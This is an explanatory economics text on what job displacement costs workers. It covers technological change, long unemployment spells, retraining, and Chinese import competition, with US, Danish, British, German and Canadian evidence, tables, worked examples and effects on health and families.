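Some people can't return to the occupation they know because the work changed while they were doing it. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured this change by how much the share of each occupation's online job advertisements that required computer or software skills grew between 2007 and 2017. Workers from the occupations where this share grew fastest had the largest losses, and the extra losses fell on people who left those occupations.

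A technical illustrator who prefers an old method can often keep using it for as long as the job lasts. After a layoff, every opening may require newer software. Suppose the old job paid $25 an hour, jobs with the new software pay $27, and the best job outside the occupation pays $18 for someone who can't use it. If 40 percent of the laid-off illustrators lack the skill, average pay after the layoff is 0.6 × $27 + 0.4 × $18 = $23.40, which is $1.60 an hour less than before, even though most of the group got a raise. At these wages, the average falls whenever more than about 22 percent of the group have to leave the occupation.

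The 45 percent figure is an average for all displaced workers and is probably too high for machine operators. Braxton and Taska report that software requirements grew most in occupations that depend on mental work, such as engineering, business and finance, and less in occupations with a lot of manual work. The occupations where these requirements grew fastest also tended to have older and better-educated workers. In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the text of patents with descriptions of workers' tasks and found that new technology displaces people at the top of the earnings distribution as well as the bottom.

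### Long spells without work

German men who went straight into a new job lost only about 5 log points of pay, and most of that loss disappeared over time. Those who spent one to three months out of work lost about 10 log points at first and were still down about 6 after five years. Men who were out of work for longer had larger and more lasting losses.

Time without work does reduce later wages, according to a 2016 study that Schmieder and colleagues cite and that two of them wrote with Stefan Bender. The study tested for cause and effect, which matters because poor prospects could again explain both the long search and the low pay. About half of the relationship between time without work and later wages disappears once Schmieder and colleagues account for the new employer's premium. The long-term unemployed therefore earn less in large part because they end up at employers that pay everyone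 less.

This also helps explain why losses are larger in recessions. In a year when German unemployment rose by two percentage points, the wage loss three years after displacement was about 13 percent, compared with an average of 7 percent. Employers laid off similar kinds of workers in those years, but the workers spent roughly twice as long without a job, and more of them ended up at low-premium employers. Changes in the premium explain around half of the extra wage loss.

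### What retraining can repair

Retraining is most likely to work when the problem is a missing skill. If every vacancy requires software that the illustrator has never used, a course in that software addresses the cause directly. Braxton and Taska therefore suggest that good policy may include support for retraining during unemployment. The course has to teach skills that employers want, and the higher-paying jobs have to exist.

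A lost premium is harder to replace. A forklift driver who goes from $22 an hour at a factory to $18 at a warehouse is just as good at the work as before, so more forklift training won't bring back the $4. Training for another occupation might, if it leads to an employer that pays well and has vacancies. But if such employers have only 50 openings and train-and-place schemes prepare 200 people for them, most of the trainees won't get one, and some of those who do will take jobs that other applicants would have got.

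A course also can't recreate a good match between worker and job, since nobody knows in advance which job will suit a particular person. Help with job search might do more. Full-time training keeps people out of work for longer, and these studies don't show whether months in a classroom reduce later pay as months of unemployment do.

The cause of the pay loss also determines how much society loses. Some laid-off workers may be just as productive in their new jobs but no longer earn more than the market rate. In that case, the economist Robert Hall pointed out in a comment on Davis and von Wachter's work, they are worse off but the economy produces as much as before. That would be a reason to compensate them. If workers instead lose jobs that suited them well, they probably produce less too, and Lachowska and colleagues think this explains much of the loss in Washington.

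## What Chinese import competition did to individual workers' earnings

To measure how Chinese imports affected workers, researchers start with the industry each person worked in before imports surged. They follow these workers for years, wherever they go next, and compare them with similar people from industries that faced little Chinese competition. This approach includes workers who kept their jobs but lost overtime, and those who left early because they expected trouble. Studies of mass layoffs leave out both groups because they start with a job loss, whatever its cause.

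### Measuring exposure to imports

Some industries faced far more Chinese competition than others. To measure this, researchers divide the growth in an industry's imports from China by its absorption at the start:

ΔIPⱼ = ΔMⱼ / (Yⱼ + Mⱼ − Xⱼ)

ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports from China of the goods that industry j makes. Yⱼ, Mⱼ and Xⱼ are the industry's shipments, imports and exports in 1991. If Americans used $20 billion worth of furniture in 1991 and yearly imports from China then rose by $3 billion, the furniture industry's exposure is 15 percentage points.

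A place's exposure depends on its mix of industries. Autor and colleagues use this formula in *Places versus people*:

ΔIPᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ΔIPⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is industry j's share of all jobs in place i at the start. In an invented example, two towns have 10,000 workers each, and exposure is 15 points in furniture, 1 point in food processing and zero outside manufacturing.

| | Oakfield | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
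| Furniture workers | 1,500 | 500 |
| Food-processing workers | 500 | 1,500 |
| Workers outside manufacturing | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Exposure | 0.15 × 15 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.3 | 0.05 × 15 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.9 |

Both towns have 2,000 factory workers, but Oakfield is more than twice as exposed. For an individual, the usual measure is the exposure of their own industry, so a furniture worker has an exposure of 15 in either town.

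### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Imports can also grow for reasons unrelated to China. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both Chinese and American factories. Imports and furniture jobs rise together, and a simple comparison would make the imports look harmless.

Researchers get around this with an instrument, a variable that predicts American imports from China but has no other connection to how American workers fare. The usual choice is the growth in Chinese exports to other rich countries in the same industry. If Chinese furniture sales also surge in Germany, Japan and Australia, the cause is probably in China. Researchers first use sales to those countries to predict the growth in American imports, then test whether workers did worse in industries where the predicted growth was larger.

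This method works only if demand for an industry's goods doesn't rise and fall together across rich countries. If demand for furniture rose in all of them at once, the prediction would include some of that demand, and the estimate would understate the harm from imports. A shared change in technology could bias the result the other way. If new machines were replacing garment workers in every rich country while Chinese clothing exports grew, the method would count job losses caused by the machines as losses caused by Chinese imports.

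### Half a year's pay over 16 years

In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn and colleagues applied this method to Social Security records for a random 1 percent of American workers. Their main sample contains 508,129 people born between 1943 and 1970 who had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991. About 106,000 of them were in manufacturing. The researchers added up what each person earned from 1992 to 2007 and divided the total by that person's average yearly earnings at the start.

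Each extra percentage point of exposure cost a worker 6.86 percent of one year's starting pay over the 16 years. Import growth was 7.30 points for a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure and 0.62 points for one at the 25th. The 6.68-point difference implies that the more exposed worker lost 46 percent of a year's starting pay relative to the less exposed one, or about $18,000 for somebody who earned $40,000 at the start.

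The estimate compares workers of the same sex, age, earnings history and length of service, at employers of the same size. It also compares industries only within ten broad sectors, so workers who make one kind of clothing are compared with workers who make another, not with car workers. Without the instrument or these adjustments, the estimated loss is only 20 percent of a year's pay. Adding the instrument alone raises it to 38 percent, as expected if American demand had masked some of the harm.

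The 46 percent loss is an average over everyone who started in these industries, including people who never lost a job. That helps explain why it is smaller than the 1.4 to 2.8 years of earnings that Davis and von Wachter found laid-off men lost.

Very little of the loss came from whole years without work. The more exposed workers had earnings in almost as many years as the others (the difference is about two weeks), but earned 2.6 percent less in each year they worked. The records don't include hours, and a year counts as worked even if the person worked only one day, so some of that 2.6 percent could come from months of unemployment.

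The loss also grew nearly twice as much from 2001 to 2007 as it had from 1992 to 2001, because imports were still accelerating and mostly hit the same industries. Exposed workers who stayed in the same line of work faced more competition every year, whereas a laid-off worker in Pennsylvania lost a job once and then had years to recover.

### Why low-wage workers lost more

Losses differed greatly between low-wage and high-wage workers. Autor and colleagues divided the sample into thirds by starting pay, ranking people only against others of the same age. The table shows the loss at each kind of employer as a percentage of one year's starting pay, again for a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure compared with one at the 25th.

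| Starting pay | First employer | Other manufacturers | Outside manufacturing or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −61% | +19% | −5% | −46% |
| Lowest third | −59% | +6% | −69% | −122% |
| Middle third | −57% | +18% | −28% | −66% |
| Highest third | −61% | +15% | +45% | −1% |

At the first employer, all three groups lost about the same. The high-wage workers then made up almost the whole loss elsewhere, mainly outside manufacturing, while the low-wage workers fell further behind. The minus 69 percent means that exposed low-wage workers earned that much less outside manufacturing than similar workers from less exposed industries did. (Most of the other figures in the two middle columns are imprecise.)

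Low-wage workers found other jobs, and over the 16 years they worked for about as long as their less exposed counterparts. But they tended to move to other factories, where they often faced import competition again. If every worker who left an exposed employer had gone straight to an industry with no Chinese competition, the link between workers' initial exposure and their exposure in 2007 would have been 60 percent weaker.

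Autor and colleagues suggest that low-wage workers stayed because factories paid them more than they could get elsewhere. Suppose a sewing-machine operator earns $12 an hour and could earn $9 in a shop. If import competition pushes the factory wage down to $10, staying still pays better, despite the pay cut and a good chance of another. High-wage workers also tended to leave before a mass layoff, while low-wage workers more often left during one. The records don't include education, so the study can't show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from schooling.

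Losses also varied with length of service, though age itself made little difference. People with less than five years at their employer lost about a full year's pay, compared with 12 percent of a year's pay for those with five years or more. Long-serving workers lose the most in the layoff studies, but those studies include only people who lost their jobs, and seniority often protects workers from layoffs. In the trade study, newer workers lost more than twice as much working time at their first employer as longer-serving workers did.

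### Denmark and the United Kingdom

Utar (2016), in *Workers Beneath the Floodgates*, studied Danish textile and clothing workers without needing an instrumental variable. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the European Union removed many of its long-standing quotas on certain Chinese textiles the next month and most of the rest in 2005. Utar compared 4,917 people who worked in 1999 at Danish firms making products the quotas had protected with 5,594 who worked at other firms in the same industry. The two groups had almost identical average pay and the same share of machine operators, and their earnings had moved together through the 1990s. Since everyone started in the same industry, a general decline in textiles or the spread of new machinery would affect both groups.

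Over nine years, a worker whose employer earned 28 percent of its revenue from the protected goods lost a total of 89 percent of one year's pay, compared with a worker whose employer made none of those goods. Nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours, and hourly pay hardly changed. Benefits and other income made up for most of the loss, so total personal income fell by only about 1 percent. In the American study, disability benefits replaced about 5 percent of lost earnings, though the records don't cover unemployment insurance or other help.

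Danish workers of every education level lost about a year or more of working time at their first employer, and most of the replacement work was in services. College graduates recovered completely. People with vocational training lost 44 percent of a year's pay, and those with no more than a general high-school education lost 143 percent. This last group found full-time service jobs but kept losing them, with spells of unemployment in between. Vocationally trained workers whose training was for office or other service work lost no significant working time, while those trained for manufacturing lost about three-quarters of a year.

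Denmark's experience makes it doubtful that low-wage American workers would have been fine if they had left manufacturing. Less-educated Danish workers did leave, in a country with plenty of job-search help and little long-term unemployment, and many still struggled because their skills were of little use in services.

British evidence fits the American pattern more closely. De Lyon and Pessoa (2021), in *Worker and firm responses to trade shocks*, found that people who started in exposed industries had lower income growth from 2000 to 2007 and spent longer out of work. Lower-paid workers and women lost more. In another version of the paper, they report that losses were worst for people who stayed in the same industry. Those who switched may have had better prospects anyway, so this doesn't show that switching would have helped the rest. *Households responses to trade shocks* (2024), which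 uses linked census records for England and Wales, adds that exposed men more often became self-employed and kept working to a later age. The American study found no such move into self-employment.

### Germany and Canada, where exports grew too

German industry faced new competition from China and Eastern Europe, but it also gained customers there. Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that the gains to workers in exporting industries offset the losses from imports on average, according to Kovak and Morrow (2024), in *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*. However, workers in industries hurt by imports did not move to other jobs enough to make up for their own losses.

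Canadian workers did recover. Kovak and Morrow used tax records for 10 percent of the country's workers to study the 1989 trade agreement with the United States, which cut Canada's average tariff on American manufactured goods from about 9 percent to almost nothing over ten years. Relative to the size of the market, Canadian imports from the United States grew about four times as much as American imports from China did between 1991 and 2011.

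Workers whose industries lost the most protection earned less at their original employer and in their original industry, but over 16 years they made up the whole loss by working in other factories, construction and services. For steadily employed workers, any remaining effect on earnings was about a tenth as large as in the American study of Chinese imports. An earlier paper, *Distributional Impacts of the Canada-US Free Trade Agreement* (Kovak and Morrow, 2023), found little effect on earnings inequality either.

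Kovak and Morrow tested several explanations for this smooth adjustment. They ruled out a strong job market, and also the possibility that Canadian industries happened to be located conveniently close to one another. The evidence supports four others:

- Workers moved quickly out of the industries that faced the most new competition.
- The United States cut its own tariffs at the same time, so related Canadian industries were growing and could use the same skills.
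- The tariff cuts did not cause mass layoffs.
- Employment in the affected industries fell mostly because fewer new workers joined, and not because existing workers lost their jobs.

When Chinese imports surged, Canada had more mass layoffs, and existing workers were hurt along with new ones. Canada adjusted well to a different trade shock, which suggests that the kind of shock matters a great deal, and that the better outcome wasn't simply due to Canadians being better at changing jobs or Canada having better policies.

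The most convincing explanation for the differences between countries is that some had more growing industries where displaced workers could find suitable jobs. A Canadian machinist who lost a job to American competition could look for work at a factory that was now selling more to Americans. In the United States, imports of Chinese manufactures were six times as large as exports to China, so few such factories were hiring. Growing exports would also help explain why the damage was smaller in Germany and Switzerland. Imported components may have helped too. Autor and colleagues cite a study that found sizeable job gains from Chinese components in Germany, but none in the United States, the United Kingdom or France.

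Branstetter, Kovak and colleagues found that Portuguese firms cut jobs because Chinese goods displaced theirs in other European countries, while Chinese competition within Portugal had minimal effects. A country can therefore lose jobs to China without importing much from it. The sizes of the losses are hard to compare across studies because, for example, the Danish figure comes from one very hard-hit industry and the American one from all of manufacturing.

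### Doubts about the instrument and the margin of error

Critics of the American research question whether sales to other rich countries isolate what happened in China. Autor and colleagues tested this in several ways, including with a measure of China's exports relative to American exports in the same foreign markets. A boom in demand for furniture in Germany raises sales from both countries, so it largely cancels out. The results were very similar, though this measure would also count the decline of an American industry that was failing for reasons unrelated to China.

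They also checked whether the exposed industries were already declining. Between 1976 and 1991, before most of the imports arrived, workers in those industries lost almost nothing compared with other manufacturing workers. Adjusting for each industry's use of computers and other equipment didn't reduce the estimated loss. These tests make it unlikely that an older decline or ordinary automation explains the result, though they can't rule out a new technology that arrived in the same industries at the same time as the imports. The Danish study supports the finding because it found large losses without using the instrument.

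The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate could be off by chance, are a separate problem. Treating the 722 commuting zones as independent makes these errors too small, so the results look more certain than they are. The zones aren't independent because towns with the same industries face the same imports and the same other problems. For example, anything else that goes wrong in furniture making affects every furniture town at once.

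The same applies to workers, since the 106,000 manufacturing workers in the American sample came from only 397 industries. When Autor and colleagues allowed for chance events that affect everyone in a group of closely related industries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 46 percent loss ran from about 13 to 78 percent. It would be wider if such events often hit several groups at once, such as clothing and shoes. The study is good evidence that exposed workers lost earnings, but much weaker evidence that they lost half a year's pay rather than a quarter of a year's.

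### Relative losses, new jobs and cheaper goods

Comparing workers, like comparing places, shows only relative losses. If Chinese imports had lowered the pay of all low-skilled Americans by 2 percent, as theory in the 1990s would have predicted, exposed and unexposed workers would have lost equally and the study would have found no effect. Conversely, if trade with China raised the earnings of less exposed workers, part of the 46 percent gap is their gain rather than a loss to more exposed workers.

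Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure changes in pay that affect a whole skill group. They did test for some of the possible gains from trade. Subtracting imported components from the measure of competition barely changed the result, but subtracting American exports to China made the estimated effect of each percentage point of competition about 40 percent smaller. Exports may have protected some workers, or the instrument may work less well for exports. Even with these adjustments, the result is not an estimate of the total national effect.

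The 46 percent figure already includes everything the exposed workers earned in new jobs. New jobs in other industries matter for the country as a whole, but they are not a reason to discount these workers' losses.

The earnings studies leave out the benefit of cheaper goods. Dorn and Levell (2024), in *Trade and inequality in Europe and the US*, found that Chinese imports contributed to substantial falls in British consumer prices, and that rich and poor households gained by similar amounts. Exposed workers benefited along with everyone else, so lower prices don't close the gap between the two groups.

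The average gain in living standards is also small compared with what the exposed workers lost. In Caliendo and colleagues' model, the gain is 0.2 percent, including the effect of lower prices, or about $80 a year for someone who earns $40,000. At the same starting pay, the more exposed worker in the American study lost an average of more than $1,100 a year. A gain of $80 for each of a hundred million workers would still add up to $8 billion a year, so the country as a whole can gain while the people who used to make the goods are much worse off.

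## Where the factory workers went: new jobs, worse jobs or none

Two workers can lose the same total earnings over 16 years in different ways. One machinist may have spent those years in a job that paid a little less, while another earned the old wage until 2004 and then never worked again. To tell such cases apart, Autor and colleagues went back to the worker records behind *Places versus people* and looked up where people who had factory jobs in 2000 were working in each year until 2019.

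### What factory workers had to lose

In 2000, factory jobs paid well compared with the jobs workers might take instead. This mattered most for workers without a four-year degree, who made up 78 percent of the manufacturing workforce.

| Share of workers in 2000 | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| In an industry with an above-average wage premium | 84% | 39% |
| No degree, in the best-paid third of all workers | 40% | 23% |
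| No degree, in the lowest-paid third | 19% | 39% |
| Degree, in the best-paid third | 69% | 47% |

Some of the earnings gap exists because factory workers were older and more often men. These differences have little effect on the industry wage premiums in the first row.

The gap in premiums had widened by 2019, when 89 percent of the remaining factory workers were in high-premium industries, compared with 37 percent of other workers. But factory workers in low-premium industries tended to live in areas with more Chinese competition. The workers who faced the most competition therefore often had less to lose than the averages suggest.

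### Where they were working in 2019

In this part of the study, a worker's exposure means the exposure of the commuting zone where they worked in 2000. The researchers adjusted for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so they were in effect comparing places like Oakfield and Millbrook, which had the same number of factory workers but different industries. They report results for a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, a common measure of spread. If exposure followed a bell curve, an area one standard deviation above the average would be more exposed than about five-sixths of all areas.

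The table applies the estimates to 1,000 former factory workers from each of two areas whose exposure differs by one standard deviation. The study gives only the differences between areas, so the four equal groups in the less exposed area are invented.

| Situation in 2019 | Less exposed area | Difference | More exposed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing job in the same area | 250 | −12 | 238 |
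| Other job in the same area | 250 | +25 | 275 |
| Job in another area | 250 | −16 | 234 |
| No job | 250 | +3 | 253 |

"No job" means no job in the payroll records, so this group includes some self-employed people and some who moved to a state outside the study. The researchers checked tax returns and found that the large majority really were out of work.

More people in the exposed area had moved into local jobs outside manufacturing, as economists would have predicted. Surprisingly, fewer had taken a job in another area. If the exposed workers had been as likely to do so as everyone else, 16 more of them would have worked elsewhere.

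These differences look very small compared with a loss of almost half a year's pay. One reason is that everyone in an area counts as equally exposed to Chinese imports. A baker at Oakfield's food-processing plant gets the same exposure as a furniture maker, though imports hardly threatened the plant. The table also leaves out pay, so a furniture maker who becomes a security guard at two-thirds of the old wage simply counts as employed.

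### Low-paid workers missed out on better jobs

The averages hide large differences between workers who started on different pay. The next table shows the effect of the same one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, again for every 1,000 workers in each group. The thirds refer to the earnings of all American workers in 2000, adjusted for inflation in later years. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

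| Pay in 2000 | In lowest third in 2019 | In middle third | In highest third | With any job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −1 | +8 | −16 | −9 |
| Middle third | +3 | +11 | −19 | −6 |
| Highest third | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

High-paid workers had come through almost unharmed by 2019. For every 1,000 of them, exposure meant 19 fewer in well-paid local manufacturing jobs but 18 more in well-paid jobs in another sector or another area.

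Everybody else mainly lost chances to move up. For example, some assemblers who were 25 and in the lowest third in 2000 would normally have become team leaders or technicians and reached the highest third by their forties, but fewer did so where Chinese competition was strong. Comparing pay before and after would not show this loss.

Autor and colleagues conclude that competition held back middle-paid workers even if they stayed in manufacturing. Of the 19 missing top earners in the middle row, 13 are missing from local manufacturing. This is plausible, since a shrinking plant needs fewer supervisors. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of middle-paid workers who stayed in local manufacturing also fell, by about 11 per 1,000. Some of the 13 may be people who left but would have been promoted if they had stayed.

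Workers also moved to lower-paying industries. Those who started in high-premium manufacturing industries were about as likely to have a job in 2019 as similar workers from less exposed areas. But 8 more per 1,000 worked in low-premium industries, and most of these additional workers had left local manufacturing.

### Temporary or permanent?

Autor and colleagues report in their yearly results that employment among exposed factory workers fell until 2010, when about 10 fewer per 1,000 had a job, and had mostly recovered by 2019. But in their summary of the same results, they write of "permanent falls in employment", which is hard to reconcile with that recovery.

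The first description fits the average worker better. The estimated shortfall in 2019 is 3 jobs per 1,000, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 fewer jobs to 2 more, so there may be no shortfall. "Permanent" is a fairer description for the low-paid and middle-paid groups. Their shortfalls of 9 and 6 jobs per 1,000 are unlikely to be due to chance, and they remained almost two decades after the imports surged.

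Even the average recovery may partly reflect jobless people growing too old to be counted, as well as people going back to work. The researchers drop people from the sample when they turn 65, so that ordinary retirement doesn't count as job loss. A machinist who was 50 in 2000, lost the job at 55 and never worked again counts as jobless in 2010 but isn't in the 2019 figures. Everyone older than 45 in 2000 had left the sample by 2019, and about half of all factory workers in 2000 were 40 or over.

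In the more carefully worded abstract of the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues write that these workers neither fully recovered their earnings nor mostly left the labour market. This fits the detailed results better than either of the other descriptions.

### The jobs that displaced workers found

Oesch and Baumann (2015) surveyed 1,203 workers in Switzerland who had lost their jobs when their manufacturing plants closed. Two years later, 69 percent had a new job, 17 percent were unemployed and 11 percent had retired. Two-thirds of those with jobs were still in manufacturing, contrary to the common belief that laid-off factory workers end up in shops and fast-food restaurants.

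In Germany, too, most workers who lost factory jobs stayed in manufacturing, but those who went into basic services lost a lot. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025) studied mass layoffs between 1990 and 2004 in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change*. They ranked workers by earning power (the worker effect in the wage equation) and called the bottom third low-wage workers. Four years after losing a factory job, 26 percent of low-wage workers were in "low-knowledge services", such as retail, hospitality and logistics, compared with 15 percent of high-wage workers. The table shows how much low-wage workers lost in each kind of new job, relative to similar people who had not lost their jobs.

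| New sector | Wage loss | Loss of employer premium |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| High-knowledge services, such as software and finance | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Low-knowledge services | 14.9% | 13.0% |

Nearly all of the difference in pay between people who end up in shops and those who find another factory job comes from what the new employers pay everyone. The people who end up in shops might be less capable, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

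Losing a factory job also hurt low-wage workers more as factory jobs became scarcer. Three years after a layoff in the late 1980s, their earnings were less than 5 percent below the expected level. By the mid-2000s, the gap was nearly 15 percent. Their chances of having any job three years after a layoff had also fallen by about 10 percentage points. High-wage workers' pay losses stayed between 10 and 13 percent over the same period.

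Helm and colleagues ruled out a change in the mix of people losing jobs in the later years. They also found that the losses grew about as fast for women as for men. Women made up 53 percent of low-wage manufacturing workers in Germany.

Timing may therefore matter as much as skill. A packer who loses a job early in an industry's decline can often move to another factory, while an equally skilled packer who loses one 15 years later is more likely to end up working in a shop.

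*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that most displaced workers in a large sample from US firms affected by trade switched industries. This doesn't show how many left manufacturing, because some may have moved from one kind of factory to another.

A new job can also be worse in ways other than pay. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, cite earlier research showing that displaced workers are less likely to have health insurance. Many Americans get insurance through an employer, so this loss can be expensive. Payroll records don't show whether a job comes with a pension, regular shifts or a union contract. If a worker moves from a unionised plant to a warehouse without a union, the earnings estimates include the pay cut but not the loss of protection against unfair dismissal.

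### The newest survey of American displaced workers

Every two years, government interviewers ask people in about 60,000 American households whether they were displaced from a job in the previous three years. The main results cover people who had held that job for at least three years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million such workers were displaced between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 642,000 had worked in manufacturing, up from 427,000 in the previous survey.

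In January 2026, 66 percent of the 3.3 million had a job again. The table compares age groups and adds details from the previous survey, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024).

| Age | Had a job, January 2026 | Had a job, January 2024 | Unemployed, January 2024 | Not in the labour force, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 73% | 75% | 17% | 9% |
| 55–64 | 57% | 55% | 16% | 29% |
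| 65 and over | 39% | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| All, 20 and over | 66% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

Unemployment was similar in the first two age groups. The older group had fewer people in work because more of them had stopped looking. Some of these people would have retired around that age anyway, so the table overstates how much displacement reduced their employment.

Figures for small groups can vary a lot between surveys. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share who had left the labour force fell from 37 percent in January 2024 to 20 percent in January 2026. Older men's behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

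Displaced factory workers have been less likely than displaced workers overall to be back at work when surveyed. In January 2024, 57 percent of them had a job, compared with 66 percent of all displaced workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Two years later, the bureau found no statistically significant change in the rate for factory workers. The gap was smaller during the China shock: among people who lost their jobs between 2003 and 2005, the bureau's figures were 65 percent for manufacturing and 70 percent overall.

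Displaced workers fared worse on pay in the latest survey than in the one before. In January 2026, about 49 percent of those who had lost one full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in January 2024. The 2024 tables break down pay changes by industry, though no published figures do so by age. Of the factory workers who had found full-time jobs and reported their old pay, 72 percent were earning at least as much as before, and 17 percent had taken a pay cut of 20 percent or more. Across all industries, 25 percent had taken a cut that large.

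So displaced factory workers were less likely than average to have a job in 2024, but those who got back into full-time work did better than average. The two facts may be connected. If the workers with the poorest prospects were still unemployed or had stopped looking for work, those with jobs would be an unusually employable group.

These results look much milder than the losses in payroll studies, mainly because the survey has no comparison group and so misses the raises that displaced workers would have received if they had kept their jobs. The published results also describe no adjustment for inflation, which was high in those years. The pay figures leave out people without a job and those who moved from full-time work to part-time work or self-employment. In the 2026 survey, about 300,000 of the 1.9 million people who had lost full-time jobs and were working again worked part-time or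 for themselves.

### Early retirement and disability benefits

Displaced workers tend to retire earlier than others, according to research that Sullivan and von Wachter cite. A warehouse job at two-thirds of the old wage may not be worth taking for a 61-year-old with a paid-off house and some savings. But a loss of earnings can also lead people to delay retirement, which may be why exposed men in England and Wales kept working to a later age.

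Disability benefits are another way out of work. Claims can be hard to interpret, because losing a job may damage a worker's health, but it may also lead someone with an old back injury to claim a benefit they didn't need while working. In the United States, the eligibility rules for disability insurance change at age 50, as Hyman and colleagues note.

Sullivan and von Wachter describe a Norwegian study by Mari Rege, Kjetil Telle and Mark Votruba, which found that workers whose plants shrank between 1993 and 1998 were more likely than others to be receiving disability insurance in 1999. In the American trade study, disability benefits replaced 5 percent of lost earnings on average, but most workers may have received nothing while a small number depended on the benefit for much of their income.

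### Deaths after job loss

Losing a long-held job seems to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1991 with Social Security death records up to 2006. They studied men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and compared the death rates of men who left in a mass layoff between 1980 and 1986 with the rates of similar men who did not.

In the year after the job loss, the displaced men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The increase shrank quickly, but 20 years later the death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase never went away, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1.0 to 1.5 years less on average. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age had little increase in their death rate.

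The first figure is a large percentage increase but a small number of deaths, because few middle-aged men die in any one year. If 4 in every 1,000 would normally die in the first year, the estimate implies 6 to 8 deaths, or 2 to 4 more than usual. Twenty years later, when the normal number might be 20 in every 1,000, an increase of 10 to 15 percent adds 2 or 3 deaths a year. The smaller percentage increase therefore adds about as many deaths each year, and it lasts much longer.

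Illness could produce the same pattern even if job loss did no harm. Employers might lay off workers in poor health first. A man with cancer might also stop working while his firm is shrinking and be mistaken for a displaced worker in the payroll records. To address both problems, Sullivan and von Wachter compared all workers at shrinking firms with workers at other firms, as Davis and von Wachter did for earnings. The results agreed with the main estimates, which is good evidence that the job losses themselves raised the death rate.

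It is less clear how the job losses raised death rates. The displaced men's long-run earnings fell by 15 to 20 percent. Based on how death rates varied with earnings in the same data, a fall of that size would account for 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase in deaths. Less predictable earnings would account for another 20 to 25 percent. But good health also helps people earn more, so these calculations may overstate the effect of earnings. Health insurance could matter too, but the records don't cover it.

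The results may not apply everywhere. Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their estimates may be somewhat too high for a typical displaced worker, because Pennsylvania's recession was so severe. European studies have had mixed results. One found higher death rates among Swedish men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, while another found no such effect in Finland. European workers usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job and often lose less pay, so the effect could well be smaller there.

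Total death rates tend to fall during recessions, which seems to contradict all this. But Sullivan and von Wachter point out that most people keep their jobs in a recession. They may work fewer hours for a while and have more time to look after themselves, without losing much of their lifetime income. A man who loses a job he has held for many years takes a lasting pay cut and gains no lasting free time.

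Autor and colleagues cite a 2020 study of death rates in whole areas, by Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, which links Chinese import competition to more deaths from risky behaviour. Results for areas can't show whether the people who died had lost factory jobs themselves. They may include former factory workers, their children, or young men who never got a factory job because the plants had stopped hiring.

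### Marriage and children

Factory job losses can also harm workers' families. A 2019 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in places with more Chinese import competition, a larger share of children came to live in poverty and with a single parent. Their explanation is that a man with a steady factory wage is a more attractive husband than one who moves between temporary jobs, so fewer couples marry when factories close.

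Like the area death rates, this evidence covers everyone in a place, not just the children of displaced workers. Studies that follow individual families are better for learning about those children. Hyman and colleagues cite three that found that children whose parents had lost their jobs got less education. If those children earn less as adults, they bear part of the cost of the layoff, and studies of the displaced workers' own earnings don't count it.

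## Why few workers moved and towns recovered without them

Places that faced strong Chinese competition lost jobs at first but later added more jobs than places that faced less. Even so, their employment rate (the share of working-age adults with a job) was probably still lower in 2019, which can happen if the number of working-age adults grows faster than the number of jobs.

The table applies estimates from *Places versus people*, in which Autor and colleagues studied whole commuting zones as well as individual workers. It compares two areas that each had 10,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in 2000 but differ in exposure by one standard deviation. The starting figures are close to the national averages. For simplicity, nothing changes in the less exposed area.

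| | Less exposed area | More exposed area, 2010 | More exposed area, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | 1,060 | 976 | 922 |
| Other jobs | 6,440 | 6,492 | 6,789 |
| All jobs | 7,500 | 7,468 | 7,711 |
| Adults aged 18–64 | 10,000 | 10,140 | 10,420 |
| Employment rate | 75.0% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

By 2019 the more exposed area has lost 138 factory jobs and gained 349 others, which leaves it with 211 more jobs than the less exposed area. But it also has 420 more adults. For 75 percent of them to work, the area would need 315 more jobs, so it is 104 short.

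Autor and colleagues split the change in the employment rate into two parts, where E is the number of jobs and P the number of adults:

E₁₉/P₁₉ − E₀₀/P₀₀ = (E₁₉ − E₀₀)/P₀₀ + (E₁₉/P₁₉ − E₁₉/P₀₀)

The first part is the effect the extra jobs would have had if the population had stayed the same. In the example, they would have raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points. The second part is the effect of population growth, which lowered the rate by 3.1 points. Together they lower the rate by one point.

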